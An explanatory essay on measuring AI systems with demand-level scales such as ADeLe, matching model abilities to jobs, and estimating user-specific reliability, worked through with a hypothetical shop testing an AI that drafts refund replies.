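A benchmark score depends on the difficulty of the items as well as on the model. ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, is a method for measuring the two separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, applied it to 15 models in four steps:

1. They wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes demand levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more.
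2. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. The 15 models answered the items. For each ability, the researchers plotted the share of right answers at each demand level, leaving out items that demanded more of any other ability.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. A model's ability is the demand level at which its curve passes 50%, and its 18 abilities together form its ability profile.

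With ability a, demand level d and steepness s, such a curve has the form

chance of success = σ(s(a − d)).

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l. Nearly everyone can solve an item at level 1, and about one person in 1,000 can solve one at level 4.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 items 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. This stability is the main advantage of an ability score over a percentage score, which changes whenever somebody adds harder items.

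A model with an ability of 4.3 may still fail some items below that level. The curve also doesn't show how reliably the model answers a single item, because the researchers graded only one answer per item.

The curves also differ in steepness. For attention, most models succeeded at demand levels of 1 or 2 and failed at level 5, so the rating predicted success well. The curves for social science knowledge were flatter, and the ratings predicted success less well.

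### One model with four different scores

The profiles can explain results like those of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning, and its scores on four tests of "reasoning" ranged from 13.3% to 90.5%.

| Test | Accuracy | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | A typical item needs level 2 quantitative, level 1 logical and no inductive reasoning |
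| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K, less than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much knowledge of natural and applied science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at around level 4, sometimes level 5 |

The model's high score on GSM8K and low score on OlymMATH Hard are consistent with the same abilities, so either score alone could mislead someone about how well it reasons. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it tests, since a model can fail GPQA questions because it doesn't know enough chemistry. Zhou and colleagues would expect little change on GSM8K if the model's quantitative ability fell to 3, but a large drop if it fell to 1.

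These explanations came after the scores were known, when it is easy to find a demand that fits them. Predicting success on new items is a harder test of the explanations.

### Predicting success on new items

An assessor is a separate program that estimates whether a model will succeed on an item before the model attempts it. Zhou and colleagues built one for each model using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each assessor's inputs were the item's 18 demand levels and the chance that a guess would be wrong.

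They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other was a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the question's words. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the full results. Each cell below shows the AUROC, then the calibration error, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

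| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839, 0.011 | 0.810, 0.022 | 0.747, 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840, 0.043 | 0.788, 0.075 | 0.692, 0.121 |
| Average of word codes | 0.805, 0.032 | 0.740, 0.047 | 0.480, 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked items no better than the fine-tuned model did. Their advantage appeared on new benchmarks, where the word codes did slightly worse than chance. The demand-based assessor trained in about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

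The demand-based assessor predicted o1, the most accurate model tested, less well than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, its AUROC for o1 was 0.710, compared with 0.704 for the fine-tuned model. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.826 and 0.740. Demand levels still gave much better calibrated predictions for o1, with an error of 0.015 instead of 0.095. An assessor like this can forecast how many items on a new benchmark a reasoning model will solve, but it predicts which ones only fairly well.

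*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by a co-author of the work, also describes the gain in AUROC as modest and suggests that the battery may have too few hard items. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, is more positive and reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure is close to the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, so the summary may have reported AUROC as accuracy, although AUROC doesn't measure the share of predictions that are right.

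### What the scales leave out

GPT-4o assigned the ratings, so errors in its judgement affect every later step. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. The levels they agreed on had an average agreement index of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, where 0.7 is usually considered good. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3 predicted success about as well as GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's agreement with people shows that it applied the rubrics as intended, but not that the rubrics include everything that makes a task hard for a language model. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK would probably get a low rating on every scale, so an assessor would predict success on a question that DeepSeek-V3 failed ten times out of ten. ADeLe should work best on tasks that place similar demands on people and models, but the most surprising failures occur where those demands differ.

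The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The most accurate was a version of o1 from December 2024. The best models still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5, so abilities above 5 are extrapolations, and finding the limits of today's leading models would require harder items. The items are also text-only, so they can't be used to predict mistakes in reading images, which made up most of the errors in Google's exam of easy questions.

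Coverage is also uneven within text. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* includes 5,631 items from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and 34 from a set of spatial puzzles. At one stage, Zhou and colleagues also removed about 12% of the remaining items because two automatic graders couldn't agree on GPT-4o's answers, but a business still has to handle ambiguous requests from its customers.

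### Matching abilities to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues proposed a way to compare a model's abilities with those a job requires. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 items, using their own list of abilities. They also asked employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming, which abilities their main activities required. Each employee divided 100 points among the five most important abilities for an activity, and 410 responses passed the quality checks.

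A model's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its abilities. If wₖ is the share of points for ability k, and cₖ is the model's level on a logarithmic scale, then

log suitability = Σ wₖcₖ.

The six models averaged 4.02 for language and 0.29 for tracking objects. For an activity with 60% of its points on language and 40% on tracking objects, the result would be 0.6 × 4.02 + 0.4 × 0.29, or about 2.5.

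This calculation uses how important an ability is to a job, not how much of it the job demands. Keeping track of objects may be essential to a job but very easy, as when a clerk has to remember which of two parcels is open. The model would get the same low score for this job as for one that involved tracking 50 parcels. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial, not as probabilities of success.

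Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second, so an employer would have learned little beyond which model was strongest overall. The ranking changed mainly among the weaker models, where GPT-4o mini moved up on building rapport. The researchers also tested their method on 20 simulated models with known abilities. The estimates correlated well with the true values (0.84 on average), but the simulation used the same assumptions as the method. The researchers haven't yet compared the scores with results at work.

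### Reliability for a stated workload

Even a perfect ability profile wouldn't establish how often a particular customer will see a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability belongs to a system and its use together, as engineers have long held for ordinary software. If P(x) is the share of requests of type x, and f(x) is the failure rate on that type, a user's overall failure rate is

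Σ P(x)f(x).

In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% like the first set and 10% like the second would see about 87% success, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 59%. Gans's model also implies that the losses from an uneven system depend on the workload.

Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system, much as a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres while an examiner wants to see ordinary driving. Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

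A claim of reliability should name the users, the version of the system, what counts as one task, what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate and the required confidence. Zhao imagines a support system that must have a rate of serious failures below 2.5% with 95% confidence. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% but an upper confidence limit of 2.9%, the company shouldn't accept the system yet. Zhao offers this as a research programme and hasn't tested the whole procedure, though most of its statistical parts are well established.

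### A claim about refund requests

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI system to draft and send the replies. (All figures for the shop are invented.) Before testing, the managers write down their claim that, for the current mix of requests and this version of the system, fewer than 3% of replies will contain a serious error, with 95% confidence.

A serious error here means a wrong decision, amount or deadline, or the disclosure of another customer's details. Clumsy wording is counted separately. The version tested includes the model, its instructions, the policy documents it can search and any checks on its output.

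The testers draw requests at random from the past 12 months, so the sample includes the January returns. They keep messages that ramble, lack order numbers or are in other languages. Two experienced employees decide the right outcome for each request without seeing the system's draft, and a third settles disagreements.

### How many requests to test

A system with failure rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, that probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. If testers see 300 successes and no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

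Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. A limit of 5% takes 59 trials, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If one trial fails, the 1% limit takes 473 trials.

The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when a system passes every trial. With 300 successes in 300 trials, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such intervals are unreliable for small tests in general, including tests with groups of related questions.

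Related questions also reduce the amount of evidence. If a system handles one request correctly, it will probably handle a reworded version correctly too, so the second success adds little. Statisticians measure the similarity with a correlation, ρ, and divide the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants of each item. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on variants of school problems. The table applies that value to 300 trials without a failure. The limits are approximate when variants are involved.

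| 300 trials made up of | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different requests | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 requests, 3 variants each | 121 | 2.4% |
| 30 requests, 10 variants each | 39 | 7.4% |
| 6 requests, 50 variants each | 8 | 31% |

Qiu also measured the effect directly. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation can be far lower for other kinds of grouping, such as programming tasks from the same software project, where ρ was only about 0.04. The shop should therefore estimate its own value from a small trial. Repeated attempts at one request need the same correction.

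### How a 97% average hides a failing task

The testers first read 1,000 random requests and sort them into four types. Only 2% are for orders paid for partly with a gift card, so a random sample of 100 requests would have a 13% chance of including none. The testers therefore draw 200 requests of each type and run each one four times, which produces 3,200 drafts.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 | Cost of each failure | Total cost |
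|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted item, returned in time | 60% | 1% | 60 | $20 | $1,200 |
| Damaged item | 25% | 3% | 75 | $40 | $3,000 |
| Late return | 13% | 5% | 65 | $20 | $1,300 |
| Part payment by gift card | 2% | 50% | 100 | $60 | $6,000 |
| All requests | 100% | 3% | 300 | | $11,500 |

The system is right 97% of the time overall, but it fails half of the gift card requests. These requests make up 2% of the work but account for a third of the failures and just over half of the cost. Ren and colleagues advise validating a model on each prediction task rather than on a whole subject.

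In the test, 14.75% of the drafts fail because the testers included far more gift card requests than customers send. Weighting each request type's failure rate by its share of the real workload lowers the figure to 3%. The standard error is at most about 0.6 points, which puts the upper limit near 4%, so the system doesn't yet meet the managers' claim.

Repeating each request shows whether failures are concentrated in particular requests or scattered by chance. Of the 200 gift card requests, 96 fail on all four attempts, 96 succeed on all four, and 8 succeed twice, so their success rate is nearly the same under pass@k and pass^k. For damaged items, the 24 failures in 800 drafts are spread over 23 requests, about what chance would produce if every request had a 3% failure rate.

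Variants can then reveal the cause of the gift card failures. The testers take a failing request and change only the payment, so that the customer paid entirely by credit card. If the error disappears, the split payment caused it. They also write pairs of requests in which a small change should alter the reply, such as a parcel posted on the last day of the return period and one posted a day later. As with the variant families in Google's exam, a system must get every version right to show that it follows the rule.

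The testers leave these invented variants out of the 3% estimate because customers may rarely write such messages. Zhao cites a study in which changing the prompt format changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 points. This shows how sensitive a model can be to format, but testers need records of real messages to estimate how often users will choose a bad one.

### When to pass a request to a person

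The gift card failures are easy to avoid because the order record shows how the customer paid. The shop sends all 200 of these monthly requests to staff, at $5 each. Staff make about 4 errors instead of the system's 100, so $1,000 in wages cuts the cost of errors from $6,000 to $240. These requests show why a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, as Prunty and colleagues argue.

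The employee shouldn't see the system's draft for these requests. Half of those drafts are wrong, and a fluent wrong draft can mislead someone who would have found the right answer alone, as happened to many of the BCG consultants.

For other requests, a review pays for itself if

share of errors caught × failure rate × cost of a failure > cost of the review.

Suppose that checking a draft costs $1.50 and that staff catch 80% of serious errors. Checking all 2,500 drafts about damaged items would cost $3,750 and save only $2,400. A confidence signal can make checking worthwhile by narrowing down which drafts to check. If disagreement between repeated drafts flags 500 of the 2,500, and those 500 contain 45 of the 75 serious errors, checking only the flagged drafts would cost $750. Staff would catch 36 errors, saving $1,440.

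The testers should use half of the requests to choose the threshold for the flag and the other half to measure its effect. Otherwise they may pick a threshold that worked by luck. The system should also abstain when it can't find the order or the relevant policy, however confident it is.

With both rules in place, failures fall from 300 to 168 per 10,000, or about 1.7%. The combined cost of errors and handovers falls from $11,500 to $6,050. Most of that improvement comes from one line in the order record, and using it required no knowledge of how the model works internally.

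An assessor could make similar decisions for work that doesn't divide into such obvious types. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the demands of each request, and refusing the request or passing it to a person or a stronger model when those demands exceed what the model can reliably do. Ashley and colleagues' report cards for models are a simpler version based on question type, and they held up reasonably well when the researchers changed the grading rubric. The shop would still need to check that either method works on refund requests.

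### Running alongside staff

Tests on past requests can't reveal every fault in the finished system, which may time out or read an old copy of the returns policy. For the next month, the shop therefore runs the whole system, including the handovers, on live requests, but sends customers only the replies that staff write independently. A grader who doesn't know who or what wrote each reply grades both replies to 1,000 randomly chosen requests.

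| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 963 | 20 |
| System wrong | 12 | 5 |

The system made 17 serious errors and staff made 25. The difference of 8 comes from the 32 requests that only one of them got wrong. If the system and staff were equally likely to be wrong on each of those requests, chance would typically produce a difference of about 6, so the trial doesn't show that the system is better than staff. It does support the managers' claim, since 17 failures in 1,000 independent requests put the upper limit on the system's serious error rate at about 2.5%.

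Grading only the replies on which the system and staff disagree takes less work than grading every reply in the sample, but it would miss any of the five shared errors in which both gave the same wrong answer.

The trial also has to test the assumption that staff catch 80% of errors. The shop can put 50 drafts with known mistakes into the review queue and make sure that none reaches a customer. If staff catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points. If they catch only 25, checking the flagged drafts about damaged items saves $900 instead of $1,440, only $150 more than the $750 it costs.

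### New versions and leaked test items

The trial's result applies to one version of the system. Zhao lists these reasons to test again: changes to the model, its instructions, its search, its filters and the routing of requests. A new grader or scoring guide can also change the measured failure rate, even when the system hasn't changed. The shop should record all these versions and, where its supplier allows it, keep the model fixed until it has tested the next version.

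A small re-test can miss a serious decline. The shop needs about 1,060 requests per version, in separate samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.7% to 3.4%. If it runs both versions on the same requests, it usually needs fewer and can see which ones the new version has started to fail. *Scales++* (2025) proposes using demand ratings like ADeLe's to select a smaller set of test items, which could make frequent checks take less work. The shop would still need to weight the results from a set chosen for its range of demands before using them to estimate its own failure rate.

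Old test items also become less useful when they leak into training data. ADeLe's scale for unusual tasks is partly meant to detect this, because a model is more likely to have seen a common item before. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on the battery's questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on these questions to such familiarity. Customers' messages are less likely to be public, but if the shop's engineers rewrite the instructions after every failed test, the system will come to fit those particular messages.

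A new sample can reveal the problem. If the system gets 98% of 300 old requests right but only 94% of 300 new ones of the same types, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should then trust the lower figure and replace the old set.

Testers must also keep variants of one request together when they divide their data. Qiu at first split the school problems separately at each level of difficulty, and found that most of the original questions in the first part also appeared in the second part in an easier or harder version. A shop would make the same mistake if it tuned its system on one wording of a complaint and tested it on another.

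### Watching for work that the sample missed

A sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of missing a type of request that makes up 0.5% of the workload, and a 74% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a month, even the rarer type would come up 10 times. If the sample missed that type and the system failed on half of those requests, about five customers a month would receive a wrong reply.

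The shop can reduce this risk by sending every request that fits no known type to a person, who also records its subject. This won't catch a new kind of request that looks like an old one, such as a subscription refund that the system treats as a refund for an unwanted item. If a type makes up 0.5% of requests, a weekly audit of 100 randomly chosen replies has about a 39% chance of including at least one, and the chance rises to 87% over four weeks. Complaints also help, but they are biased, since a customer who receives too large a refund may not write in.

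The shop also has to monitor the mix of known types. If gift card requests rose from 2% to 12% after Christmas, the overall failure rate would rise from 3% to 7.8% without the handover rule. With the rule, the shop would avoid most of those errors, but staff would have 1,200 gift card requests to answer instead of 200. The shop has to plan for enough staff to answer them, or it will be under the most pressure to let the system reply just when the system is most likely to fail.

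Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of signalling a problem when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks is 46%. The shop could respond to a first alarm by grading a larger sample, and stop automatic replies for that type of request if that sample confirms the rise. A single disclosure of another customer's details is serious enough to justify stopping at once.
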